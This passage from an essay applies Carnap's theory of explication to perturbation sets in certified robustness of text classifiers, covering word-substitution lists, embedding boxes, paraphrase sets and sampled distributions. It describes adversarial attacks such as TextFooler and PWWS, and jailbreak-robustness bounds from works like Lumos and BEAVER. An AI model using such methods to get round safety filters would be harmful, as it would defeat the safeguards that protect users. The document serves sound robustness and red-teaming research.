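This combination has a problem, because the proof requires the refilled text to depend only on the words that the mask leaves visible, but a program has to see "wonderful" to look up a synonym for it. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, each hidden word does get a substitute for that word. If a changed version of the review says "dreadful" instead, its gap might receive "awful" where the original's receives "superb", and the two copies would no longer match. The certificate over all possible words therefore seems to require a refill that ignores the hidden word, as a masked language model's guess would.

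Their set also starts from a shortened text. A language model ranks the words by importance, the program keeps a fixed number of them, and the limit on changes applies to the words it keeps. If it kept ten words of the film review, they might be "slow start acting wonderful ending moved happily watch film again". The certificate would then cover changes to those ten words, but it would not directly cover changes to the full review, because those could alter which words the program keeps.

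A related rule, from *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), divides a prompt's tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) into structural and semantic ones. The structural tokens must stay the same, while up to R of the semantic tokens can be replaced with any other tokens. For example, if a prompt consisted of an instruction to classify a review followed by the review, a designer could hold the instruction fixed and let only the review vary.

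A set defined by counting replaced words contains only texts of the original length. Edit distance allows other lengths because it counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Beginning the review with "It was a slow start" takes two insertions, so no word-for-word set contains the result. "I would not happily watch this film again" takes one insertion. The method in *AdaptDel* (2025) makes its random copies by deleting parts of the text. Deletion suits edit distance because texts of different lengths can shrink to the same copy.

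### Drawing a region around an embedding

A single embedding can represent a whole sentence, which allows a different kind of rule. Write E(x) for the embedding of text x and E(x)ⱼ for the number at place j. The simplest region is a cube, which contains every point whose numbers all lie within a fixed distance ε of the original's. The corresponding set of texts is

S(x) = {x′ : |E(x′)ⱼ − E(x)ⱼ| ≤ ε for every j}.

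Casadio uses embeddings of 30 numbers and tries cubes with ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.005. The sides are 0.1 and 0.01 long, so making ε ten times smaller reduces the volume from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻⁶⁰.

Anyone with the embedding model can check whether a particular text belongs to this set, but nobody can list its members directly from the cube. The embedding turns sentences into points, and there is no general way to turn a point back into a sentence. Most points in the cube don't correspond to any sentence. To find members for the film review, one would have to write down candidates such as "the acting is superb" and "the acting is dreadful", embed each one and check whether its point is inside the cube.

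A cube also extends equally far in every direction, whether or not real rewordings lie there. Casadio instead generates several variants of a sentence, embeds them along with the original, and draws a box from the smallest to the largest value of each number in the embeddings. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. If the review lay at (0.2, 0.5) and two rewordings at (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the box would run from 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction and from 0.4 to 0.6 in the other. A new rewording at (0.35, 0.5) would fall inside it, and one at (0.45, 0.5) would not.

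If the points lie along a diagonal, an upright box around them is mostly empty space. Casadio therefore rotates the axes to follow the directions in which the points vary most, which makes the box tighter. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, would fit better still. But the work needed to build one grows as the number of points raised to half the number of dimensions. For seven sentences and 30 dimensions that is 7¹⁵, or nearly five trillion, whereas a box needs only a minimum and a maximum for each dimension.

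A larger box can surround many sentences of one class, but it may also contain known sentences of another class. For each of these unwanted sentences, Casadio's program moves one side of the box just far enough to exclude it, choosing the side that cuts off the fewest wanted sentences. This removes only the unwanted sentences that someone has already collected. Splitting the class into clusters and drawing a box around each one also reduces the problem.

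Interval bound propagation uses a box only to prove something about a set that is already defined. Casadio's box defines the set itself and is built from a handful of examples. None of the method's certificates cover a good rewording that lies outside the box.

The result therefore depends on how the program generates the examples. Casadio uses typing errors, word changes and rewritten sentences. The word changes include deleting or repeating a word, changing the tense and adding a negation. Negation is reasonable for the question "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", since someone who writes "if you are not a chatbot" is still asking whether they are talking to a machine. But in the film review it could produce "the acting is not wonderful". Casadio leaves negation out for medical questions, where "no pain when straightening knee" might need a different label from "pain when straightening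 knee".

Casadio generates rewritten sentences with Vicuna, a chatbot, and Polyjuice, a language model designed to produce counterfactual versions of a sentence. These versions may deliberately say something different, so Polyjuice is an odd source of rewordings. Casadio prompts Vicuna to rephrase a sentence five times, without mentioning meaning. Vicuna can turn "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?", which presupposes a much longer illness.

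### Collecting paraphrases from a language model

A researcher can also use the paraphrases themselves as the set, without using geometry. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes this approach for guard models, which rate whether a chatbot's answers are safe. A language model receives an answer with the instruction "Rephrase the following sentence while preserving its original meaning and tone". A second language model judges each paraphrase, and only those it confirms as equivalent enter the set.

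For the film review, this method could produce the version that begins "It starts slowly, but the cast is superb", which word lists cannot generate. The judge should reject a version that calls the acting dreadful, but any mistakes the judge makes will carry over into the set.

The instruction also states what a rewording must keep, which is close to Carnap's first step of clarifying the explicandum. These requirements vary between studies. *Guarding the Meaning* requires rewordings to keep the tone as well as the meaning. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o mini writes five paraphrases of each exam-style question. The instruction requires it to keep the original meaning, avoid negations and leave questions as questions, but does not mention tone. The model refused to paraphrase 31 of the 53,966 questions, usually because explicit language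 or other content triggered its safety rules. Those questions have no paraphrase set, so this method can leave out questions with sensitive wording.

Both projects use paraphrases for testing, and the first also uses them for training. Neither offers a certificate for all paraphrases of a text. A researcher can run the classifier on five paraphrases and establish exactly what it does on each, but this doesn't establish what it would do on a sixth.

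### Sampling from a distribution of rewordings

Researchers can treat a language model's output as a probability distribution and use a sample to estimate how often the classifier or chatbot fails across the whole distribution, including on texts the model could have written but did not. Suppose someone independently draws 300 rewordings of the film review and the classifier labels all of them positive. If 1% of the distribution flipped the label, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researcher can therefore say with roughly 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such rewordings flip the label.

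*BEAVER* (2025) applies this approach to language models that receive the same request under many system prompts and paraphrases, some of them hostile. From 300 prompts per task, it concludes with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the hostile contexts in a privacy task are risky for each of five models. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe answer to individual requests, using for each request 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's safety training. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, this probability is between 0.60 and 1 for one request and between 0 and 0.56 for another.

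Such a guarantee applies only to texts produced in one particular way. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which covers language models that act as judges, the guarantee holds for a distribution fixed by the generating model, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the mix of prompts it receives. The mix can include jailbreaks, but changing any of these four things requires a new calculation on fresh labelled examples.

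None of these three works proves that an output stays the same for every paraphrase. A distribution can give a harmful wording so small a probability that a sample almost never includes it, but an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time. A guarantee over a distribution suits someone who expects ordinary users to vary their wording much as the generator does. A strict certificate still needs a set with a membership rule, and the table lists the rules and the choices each leaves to the designer.

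| Family | When x′ counts as a permitted rewording of x | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Every word of x′ is the original word or a substitute on the list for its position | Source of the lists, number of neighbours, maximum distance, context filter |
| Word lists with a limit | As above, and at most k words differ | The same, plus k |
| Limited changes of any kind | x′ differs from x by at most k replaced words, or by at most k edits | k, the unit of change, any parts that have to stay fixed |
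| Cube around an embedding | Every number in the embedding of x′ is within ε of the corresponding number for x | Embedding model, ε |
| Box around generated variants | Every number in the embedding of x′ lies between the smallest and largest values for x and its variants | Embedding model, method and number of variants, rotation |
| Paraphrase list | A language model wrote x′ and a judge accepted it | Both models, the instructions, number of paraphrases |
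| Distribution of rewordings | No fixed rule; the generator gives each text a probability | Generator, sampling settings, sample size, confidence level |

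## Do the sets match what people count as the same meaning?

Carnap's similarity criterion requires that people be able to use the new concept "in most cases in which the explicandum has so far been used". Brun reads "most cases" as the cases relevant to the purpose at hand, rather than a numerical majority. For example, biologists define berries in a way that excludes strawberries and includes aubergines. This definition suits botany but not cooking, no matter how many other fruits it classifies as a cook would.

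Counting would be especially misleading for perturbation sets, because almost none of the film review's 3.7 × 10¹⁵ variants will ever reach a classifier. If reviewers usually reword by shortening or reordering their sentences, the set may contain none of the cases that matter. Those cases are the wordings ordinary users choose and, if someone has a reason to fool the classifier, the odd ones an attacker could find.

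### Is it worse for a set to be too wide or too narrow?

False members make a perturbation set too wide, and missing rewordings make it too narrow. Most sets have both faults. In a discussion of Carl Hempel's attempt to define when evidence confirms a hypothesis, Carnap wrote that finding an explicatum too narrow is "a much less serious objection than the result that it is too wide". The zoologists' replacement for "fish", which leaves out whales and seals, fits this ranking. But Brun notes that Carnap also approved of explicata that were wider than the old concept, and concludes that there is no general rule.

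For certificates, the ranking is usually reversed, and leaving out a genuine rewording is worse than including a text with a different meaning. A certificate covers every text in S(x), so it covers every genuine rewording there, whatever else the set contains. Adding "the ending relocated me" to the set for the film review does not weaken the guarantee for "the ending touched me". A rewording missing from the set has no guarantee, so the classifier may give it any label.

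Carnap's ranking fits attacks better. An attack produces a text in S(x) that changes the classifier's answer. If that text is a false member, the new answer may be correct, in which case the attack has revealed no fault. If the set is too narrow, the attack misses some faults, but the ones it finds are still real.

False members do cause problems for certificates. Suppose the set for the short review "The acting is wonderful" contains "The acting is dreadful". A classifier that labels both texts correctly cannot be certified on this review, but one that ignores the adjective can. Training for certified robustness over such a set therefore rewards a network for ignoring real differences in meaning.

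Some networks already have certificates of this kind. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves that certain networks keep their label on certain texts when any single word is replaced by any other, even if the new word is not a synonym or does not fit the grammar. This may be the right behaviour for a long film review, because one word seldom decides the verdict. For a four-word review, it would mean that the label does not depend on the only word that expresses an opinion.

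The harm a false member does also depends on the label. Casadio considers a filter that recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", the language model Vicuna wrote "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. If a certified region around the original contained this sentence, the filter would be certain to misclassify it, and the chatbot would announce needlessly that it is a machine, which is only a nuisance. A false member would do more harm in a filter for dangerous requests. If a region certified as harmless contained a dangerous request, the filter would be certain to let it through.

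### How many substitutes keep the sense of the word?

The most detailed count of false substitutes comes from research on attacks. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet, against a BERT-based classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. The attack swapped 26,600 words across 4,140 stories. For each swap, a program identified the original word's sense in its sentence, and the researchers checked whether WordNet lists the substitute as a synonym for that sense. It did for 20.2% of the swaps. Another 75.4% used a synonym for a different sense, and about 3.8% used another form of the same word, such as a different tense.

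They illustrate the problem with the film review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet gives "commend" as a synonym. The word can also mean to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. For that sense WordNet gives "urge" and "advocate". An attack that ignores the difference between the two senses can produce "I highly urge it".

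The 75.4% is only an indirect measure of how many substitutes change the meaning. WordNet draws fine distinctions, so "I highly advocate it" counts as a failure, although most readers would still take it as praise. The program that identifies senses can also make mistakes, which may make good substitutes look like mismatches. PWWS also looks for swaps that change the classifier's answer, and those are probably worse substitutes than random draws from the same lists.

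A second count in the same paper is closer to certification because it covers whole lists of candidates and includes counter-fitted embeddings, which Jia and colleagues use to define their certified sets. Chiang and Lee took words that another attack, TextFooler, had changed in news stories and collected thirty candidates for each from three sources. The table gives the average number of candidates of each kind.

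| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms for the right sense | Synonyms for another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT's guesses with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT's guesses with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

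An average of 0.22 right-sense synonyms among a word's thirty nearest neighbours means that at least 78% of the words had none. Jia and colleagues use at most the eight nearest, so on the same words and embeddings their lists could not contain more of these synonyms. Even if all of them were among the nearest eight, they would make up less than 3% of a full list on average. The filter that checks whether a substitute fits its sentence only removes candidates, so it cannot add the missing synonyms.

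These figures make the lists look worse than they probably are, because nobody rated the words in the last column. "Superb" is a reasonable substitute for "wonderful" in a film review, but it would count as "everything else" unless WordNet put both words in the same synonym set. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people judged 400 swapped words in context and were more likely to accept a swap when the two words were closer in the embedding.

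Distance is therefore informative, but much better at some distinctions than others. Chiang and Lee tested how well similarity between counter-fitted embeddings separates right-sense synonyms from other words. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.980 against antonyms and 0.900 against random common words, but only 0.627 against synonyms for the wrong sense. So a stricter distance limit should keep "dreadful" off the list for "wonderful", but may well leave "relocated" on the list for "moved".

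When the researchers replaced words in longer passages from news stories with antonyms, the similarity between the old and new embeddings fell about as much as it did with synonyms. When they used random common words instead, the similarity stayed roughly above 0.80. Attacks often accept any substitution that keeps it above about 0.85, or above an even lower limit. Other encoders behaved similarly. This is a concern for methods that certify a region around a sentence's embedding, because a version with the opposite meaning may lie as close to the original as a good rewording.

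### What do readers make of the altered texts?

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether changes to a text preserved its meaning. They avoided asking whether two texts were "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. Answers ran from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the researchers proposed a minimum average of 4 for a valid change. Texts altered by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70 respectively. In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

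Jia and colleagues started from GeneticAttack when they designed their certified sets, but their fixed word lists limit how far a text can drift, so the sets may score better than 2.70. They could also easily score worse, because an attack stops as soon as the label changes (TextFooler altered about 19% of the words in a collection of short film reviews), while a typical member of a product of word lists has a new word at most positions that have substitutes. Nobody seems to have asked people to rate random members of the certified sets.

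Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules. They used human ratings to set minimum similarities of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. On IMDB film reviews, the average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06 and the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. On Yelp business reviews, the rating rose from 3.05 to 3.94, just short of the proposed minimum, and the success rate fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. Many of the classifier's apparent failures may therefore have been responses to false members. But the stricter rules also exclude some good rewordings, and an attack with fewer texts to choose from would succeed less often anyway.

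Readers accept more swaps when the question is about the label. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap, using 100 successful attacks built from counter-fitted synonyms. Their answer stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and for 71% of the nearby variants on which the classifier had proved vulnerable. Some of the changed answers may be noise, since people do not always judge the same text the same way twice. Even so, swaps that changed readers' judgments in 15% to 29% of cases are a poor test of whether a classifier's answer should stay the same.

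### Can good substitutes make a bad set?

Each text in a product of word lists can contain many swaps, so a small error rate per word becomes a large one per text. If each swap preserves the meaning with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that ten swaps all preserve it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and for twenty swaps it is about 0.36. Without independence, the figure for ten swaps can range from 0.50, if no text contains two mistakes, to 0.95, if all the mistakes occur in the same texts.

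Even when 95% of the listed substitutes are correct, most texts in a set can contain at least one bad substitute. The twenty words of the film review have 100 substitutes. Suppose five of these are bad, each on the list for a different word. At each of those five positions, five of the six options are good (the original word and four substitutes). The share of texts with no bad substitute is therefore (5/6)⁵, or about 40%.

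If every list has one bad substitute out of five, the share of texts without a mistake falls to (5/6)²⁰, or about 2.6%.

Both calculations assume that a text is safe when each of its swaps is safe. This overestimates safety, because small changes in meaning add up. Limiting the number of swaps helps with both problems. With at most three swaps, the probability that all are safe is at least 0.95³, or about 0.86, assuming independence.

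Jia and colleagues certified that a network labels 74.2% of IMDB reviews correctly and keeps the right label across every variant in their sets. If many of these variants change the meaning, one explanation for the result is that the changes seldom affect whether a long review is positive. Another is that the network has learned to ignore words that ought to matter. The certificates are valid either way, and only human labels for members of the sets could show how much each explanation contributes.

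### Are rewordings from language models better?

A language model can reword a whole sentence at once instead of combining separate word choices, which avoids one source of error but not all of them. Casadio asked two annotators to rate 290 pairs of original and altered sentences, 160 from questions about whether a chatbot is a robot and 130 from medical questions. Rules for typing errors and word changes produced 190 of the altered sentences, and the language model Vicuna wrote the other 100.

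The two annotators gave the lowest of four scores for meaning to 18% and 16% of Vicuna's versions of the robot questions, and judged the original label wrong for 20% and 24%. They marked fewer labels wrong for the rule-based changes to the same questions. Out of 110, one annotator marked one label wrong and the other marked five, and each was unsure about roughly a tenth.

Ten of those 110 changes were negations. Even if every label marked wrong was for a negation, one annotator rejected at most one of the ten and the other at most five. The ratings therefore give some support for allowing negation in these questions, although the annotators may have been unsure about some of the ten.

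A rewrite can also keep the meaning of a text but change its correct label. Both annotators gave a high score for meaning to a pair in which "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" became "does that make it a machine or a person", but they rejected the label because the new version no longer asks about the chatbot. Morris and colleagues imagine a clearer case, a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" may preserve the meaning of a passage but change its correct label, so even a set of perfect synonyms would be wrong for this task.

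The annotators in Casadio's study often disagreed about individual sentences. Their agreement, measured by a correlation that equals 1 when all ratings match, was 0.29 for labels and 0.43 for grammar. Casadio describes both as below satisfactory and agreement on meaning as moderate. Agreement on grammar was low because one annotator counted spelling mistakes as bad grammar and the other did not. The label figure is harder to interpret. Two people who each answered "correct" at random 85% of the time would agree on about 75% of sentences, so high approval from both is little evidence that they approve of the same ones. But this kind of correlation tends to be low when nearly all answers are the same. Two annotators are too few to determine how much real disagreement there is.

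More recent studies, which use newer models or stricter checks, generally report better results:

- In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three researchers compared 328 instructions for AI agents with paraphrases of them. The final count was 319 pairs, or 97.3%, that asked for the same task.
- In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five annotators checked paraphrases that had already passed automatic filters. Agreement that the meaning was the same exceeded 92% on all four datasets.
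- In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 paraphrases of 100 questions. By majority vote, 83% of single paraphrases kept the intent and the facts of the original question.

These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the annotators answered different questions about different material. Students working on *Hallucination-R1* had to reject any paraphrase that added, removed or changed a key condition, while the annotators of agent instructions only had to decide whether the task was the same. A short instruction to fetch an object also contains less meaning that a paraphrase could change than a film review with mixed opinions does.

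A certificate over a paraphrase set applies to all of its members, so the share of sets containing only valid paraphrases matters too. If each paraphrase had an 83% chance of being valid, five independent paraphrases would all be valid only about 39% of the time. At 97.3% each, all five would be valid about 87% of the time.

Automatic filters can remove some of the bad paraphrases. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people annotate 4,452 paraphrases written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 under five instructions. Quality varied among the candidates for each sentence, so they built filters and compared them with the human judgements. When the instruction was to make the style more formal, people accepted 92.6% of the paraphrases that passed the filter. They accepted 42.6% for switching between active and passive sentences, and only 66.6% for replacing words with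 synonyms, which looks like the simplest of these tasks. Not all the rejected paraphrases changed the meaning, since the annotators also required paraphrases to sound natural and follow the instruction strictly.

### Which rewordings are missing?

All of these studies take texts produced by an attack, a rule or a language model and count the bad ones. This can reveal texts that don't belong in the set, but not rewordings that are missing from it. To find those, researchers would have to collect the different ways people express the same thing and check how many are in the set. Chataigner and colleagues point out that privacy rules make such data hard to get, and that paraphrases a model generates without specific instructions may not resemble what users write. Casadio measures coverage for embedding regions, but with artificial rewordings.

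For word-for-word substitution, nobody needs such data to see that every rewording with a different number of words is missing. The five kinds of paraphrase that Chataigner and colleagues study show how much this excludes:

| Kind of change | Original | Rewording | Same number of words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition | Results of the competition | Results for the competition | Yes |
| Synonym | Google bought YouTube | Google acquired YouTube | Yes |
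| Active to passive | Pat loves Chris | Chris is loved by Pat | No |
| Formal style | I got your email | I have received your email | No |
| African American English | They are walking too fast | They walking too fast | No |

Better synonym lists would not help with the last three examples. The third of these also shows that missing rewordings may affect some people more than others. If a company certifies its classifier on standard English with word-for-word substitution, speakers who leave out "are" get no guarantee, however high the certified accuracy.

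A paraphrase list can contain all five kinds of change, but it is usually very short, and stricter checks for false members shorten it further. For example, the strictest procedure in *Same Question, Different Answers* keeps a paraphrase only if several language models all judge it equivalent.

### When does a certificate change the subject?

A perturbation set that is very different from ordinary rewording is open to Strawson's objection that explication changes the subject. Strawson thought it "utterly irrelevant" to offer scientific definitions to someone puzzled by everyday concepts. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a person who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

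In *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Pinder (2018) argues that Strawson's objection is more careful than this comparison suggests. In Strawson's view, everyday concepts have purposes that scientific ones do not share, and many philosophical puzzles depend on those purposes. For example, if an object feels warm to one person and cold to another, measuring its temperature does not tell us whether it is really either. A philosopher has to find the mistake in the reasoning behind the puzzle and explain why it was tempting.

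Carnap blamed vague words for many such puzzles and thought that some would disappear once they were stated precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also saw no sharp line between ordinary and constructed languages, because scientific precision developed gradually.

Brun's reply is easier to apply to certificates. Using the biologist's definition of a berry in a kitchen does change the subject, but this shows only that the definition is not similar enough to the everyday concept for cooking. The remedy is to state in advance which departures from ordinary use are acceptable for a given purpose. Brun accepts Strawson's point where the everyday concept is the subject of study.

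Whether a certificate changes the subject therefore depends on what someone wanted to know. If an engineer wants to compare two training methods on the same lists of substitutes, certificates for those lists provide the relevant comparison. For an insurer worried about claimants' choice of words, a certificate for word swaps changes the subject if claimants rephrase whole sentences, but a set that included their rewordings would fix the problem.

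Readers can easily miss the change of subject when a paper keeps the everyday word for its new concept. In *SAFER* (2020), the certificate covers replacements from a table of "synonyms". *SAFER* suggests building this table from GloVe embeddings, in which antonyms can also lie close together. It also assumes that if one word is listed as a synonym of another, the second is listed as a synonym of the first. Any two words paired in the table are synonyms by the paper's definition, whether or not a reader would accept the swap. Pinder calls an explication partial when a theorist introduces a new concept but keeps using the old one in the same theoretical work. This is legitimate, but a reader who takes "synonym" in its ordinary sense will think the certificate guarantees more than it does.

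Strawson's objection is strongest when a researcher asks whether a model understands that two sentences mean the same thing. A program that labels every text positive satisfies f(x′) = f(x) on any perturbation set, even one that matches human judgement perfectly. Its labels are provably consistent across every rewording of every positive review, but it also gives "The acting is wonderful" and "The acting is dreadful" the same label.

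## Are the sets exact, and are they simple?

A perturbation set that misses many ordinary rewordings can still be useful if it is exact, meaning that everyone can tell which texts it contains. Carnap's exactness criterion, as Österblom quotes it, requires precisely stated rules of use that give the new concept a place in "a well-connected system of scientific concepts".

Brun finds several requirements under this heading. The rules must be explicit, because without explicit rules no new concept has been proposed. They must also be unambiguous and not lead to contradictions. Unlike Carnap's four official criteria, these conditions do not come in degrees, so gains elsewhere cannot make up for breaking them. Another requirement limits vagueness, the extent to which the rules leave cases undecided. Carnap called greater precision the only essential requirement of an explication, but Brun asks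 only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old one, since "piscis" would improve on "fish" even if both were equally vague. Finally, an exact concept may draw fine distinctions, as temperature does between two "hot" days that differ by half a degree.

Österblom distinguishes sharpening a concept from narrowing it, because a concept can become less vague without covering fewer things. For example, the set in *CluCERT* includes every text made by replacing up to a fixed number of words with any other words. This set is perfectly sharp, even though it is in one respect much wider than ordinary rewording.

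### Looking words up

Word lists meet most of these requirements. Anyone who has the lists for the twenty-word film review can decide with twenty lookups whether another text belongs to its set. The answer doesn't depend on whether a reader thinks "superb" is stronger praise than "wonderful". But the rule needs to specify what counts as a word. If one program treats "well-acted" as a single word and another splits it in two, they will look up different lists and get different sets.

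A plain list distinguishes only between words that are on it and words that aren't. *Text-CRS* (2023) calls it unrealistic to treat all the synonyms of a word alike. Its method ranks substitutes by how close their embeddings are to that of the original word, and when it makes random copies of a text, it replaces "good" with "excellent" more often than with "admirable". Other sets also allow degrees. If a set limits the number of changed words, for instance, one can find the smallest limit at which it includes a given text.

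Carnap preferred concepts with numerical degrees where they were available, but he did not think a number was valuable in itself. He mentioned psychologists who had defined a quantity by describing tests exactly, failed to find laws connecting it with anything else, and eventually dropped it. A word's rank in a list of substitutes could turn out the same way if it has little to do with how readers judge the words.

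### Choosing a threshold

Many synonym lists depend on a threshold that somebody chose. In *SAFER*, two words count as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their embedding vectors is at least 0.8. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A word with a similarity of 0.801 is on the list and a word with 0.799 is not, although nothing about their meanings changes at 0.8.

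So the border is sharp, but its position is a choice, as it is in laws that set adulthood at eighteen. Carnap would not have minded, but the chosen number can determine the result. Casadio drew cubes around the embeddings of questions that ask whether a chatbot is human. For 88.67% of the cubes that extended 0.005 in each direction, ERAN, a program that verifies neural networks, proved that the network labels every point correctly. It could not prove this for any of the cubes that extended 0.05.

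Casadio also generated 144,500 variants of the questions and counted how many fell inside a cube. The small cubes contained 1.95% of them and the large ones 38.47%. Someone who reads that a network is verified for 88.67% of questions therefore needs to know both the threshold and which texts it allows.

### Chains of near-synonyms

Suppose the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.8, and three words A, B and C are such that A and B have a similarity of 0.85, as do B and C. Both pairs pass. It is tempting to conclude that A and C must be close as well, but they need not be. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) starts from the fact that the angle between A and C can be as large as the other two angles combined. This gives a lower limit:

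sim(A, C) ≥ cos(arccos sim(A, B) + arccos sim(B, C)).

A similarity of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 31.8°. Two such angles total about 63.6°, whose cosine is 0.445. The similarity between A and C can therefore lie anywhere from 0.445 to 1, and after a third step of the same size it can fall below zero. *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021) uses the same inequality to skip unnecessary comparisons when clustering data.

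"Within the threshold" is not transitive, because A can be within the threshold of B, and B of C, without A being within it of C. To guarantee that two steps never end below 0.8, each step would need a similarity of at least 0.949, and longer chains would need stricter limits. These are worst cases that most pairs of words will not reach, but long chains do exist in real vocabularies. When Jia and colleagues linked words to their neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, "good" and "bad" ended up in the same group.

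A rule has to measure every substitute against the original text, as Jia and colleagues do in their lists. The attack they started from measured substitutes against the latest altered version, and they describe it as having a "hard-to-define attack surface".

Anchoring the lists to the original does not remove the chains, however. Suppose a researcher certifies one review, then certifies a second review from its set, and the second certificate covers a third review that was not in the first set. The classifier must give both the first and third reviews the same label as the second. If a chain of single-word swaps led from "The film was good" to "The film was bad", and every review along it had a certificate, the classifier would have to give both ends the same label. A classifier that labels both ends correctly must therefore lack a certificate for at least one review on the chain.

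This is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough of them does. A filter that checks whether each word fits its sentence might break some chains. Where such a chain remains, no improvement in training or proof methods can make an accurate classifier certifiable on every text.

### When a language model decides

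Researchers can publish the paraphrases that a language model accepted as equivalent to a text. This finite list is as exact as a list of words. Exactness is harder to achieve if the set must also include every unchecked text that the model would accept.

If the model, its instructions and its settings stay fixed, the judge is a definite program that can be run on any pair of texts. Changing the model version or the instructions may change the verdicts, and therefore the set. The verdict can also vary between runs, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose a judge accepts "The ending made me cry" as a rewording of "The ending moved me" on 70% of runs. Two researchers who each run it once will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If each takes the majority of three runs, they will still disagree about 34% of the time.

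One could define membership as acceptance on more than half of all possible runs. That would make the border sharp again, but researchers could only estimate from samples which side of it a text is on. Tran (2026) promises that the same request to *perturber*, a catalogue of ways to alter a text, will always produce the same output, but exempts every alteration that a language model writes.

Tran also used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether altered texts kept their meaning. The model picked its most probable answer each time, which removes most of the randomness but does not make the verdicts correct. It accepted one rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The paper prints only the start of that rewrite, so the rest may restore the original question, but the example gives some reason to doubt the model's verdicts.

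The instruction given to a judge model is typically to decide whether two texts have the same meaning, which is the concept the perturbation set is supposed to replace. Readers can't learn from the instruction how to treat borderline cases, because only the model's weights settle them. Carnap wanted explicit rules that connect a new concept to other exact ones. A model can give a definite answer without providing any such connection, so a judge model is much better at reducing vagueness than at making the rules explicit.

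### The embedding gap

A region around an embedding is defined exactly in numerical terms. With 30 dimensions, as in Casadio's work, checking whether a sentence's embedding lies inside a box takes at most 60 comparisons. The set depends on the embedding model, but this makes it no less exact than a set that depends on a word list.

Most points in a region match no sentence, so it is hard to get back from numbers to sentences. Casadio's term "embedding gap" covers both this difficulty and a linguistic one, that the embedding model may put sentences with different meanings close together.

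Because so few points match a sentence, a valid proof may cover almost no real text. In Casadio's experiment with medical questions, ERAN verified 97.86% of the small cubes, but only 10 of 11,209 generated variants fell inside any of them. A region's volume is a poor guide to how many sentences it contains. For the questions about chatbots, boxes drawn around word-level variants filled only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the smallest box enclosing the training sentences, yet they contained 47.67% of the test variants. Some of these came from the same kinds of alteration used to draw the boxes, so the share could be lower for questions that real users write.

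A set can be exact even if nobody can list all its members, as with the prime numbers. Anyone who knows the definition of a prime understands what makes a number prime. A box in embedding space provides an exact test for membership without that kind of understanding. If we learn that the seventeenth number of an embedding must lie between 0.12 and 0.19, we still don't know which wordings qualify. Exactness is therefore not enough for a user who wants to know what a certificate covers.

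### One name for different sets

A rule may be unambiguous within one paper while its name means something else in another. Casadio lists sixteen earlier methods for certifying language classifiers and describes the alterations in eight of them as word substitution, in two cases combined with character changes, but the rules behind this label differ considerably. Jia and colleagues take up to eight near neighbours of each word, then filter them with a language model. *SAFER* presents its lists as similar to these, but accepts every word above the threshold of 0.8, however many there are. Bouri and colleagues' definition has the limit of eight neighbours but no language-model filter.

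These differences make results hard to compare. Jia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 74.2% for their method on IMDB film reviews, but *SAFER* tested the same method and reported 79.74%. The different word lists may explain the gap, although the training could have differed too.

The term "perturbation set" is also ambiguous. In *SAFER*, it means the words from which the method draws random substitutes when it makes copies of a text for a majority vote. These include words reachable through chains of synonyms, cut to the hundred closest. The certificate covers only direct synonyms, so a reader who took "perturbation set" in its usual sense would think the certificate covered far more than it does.

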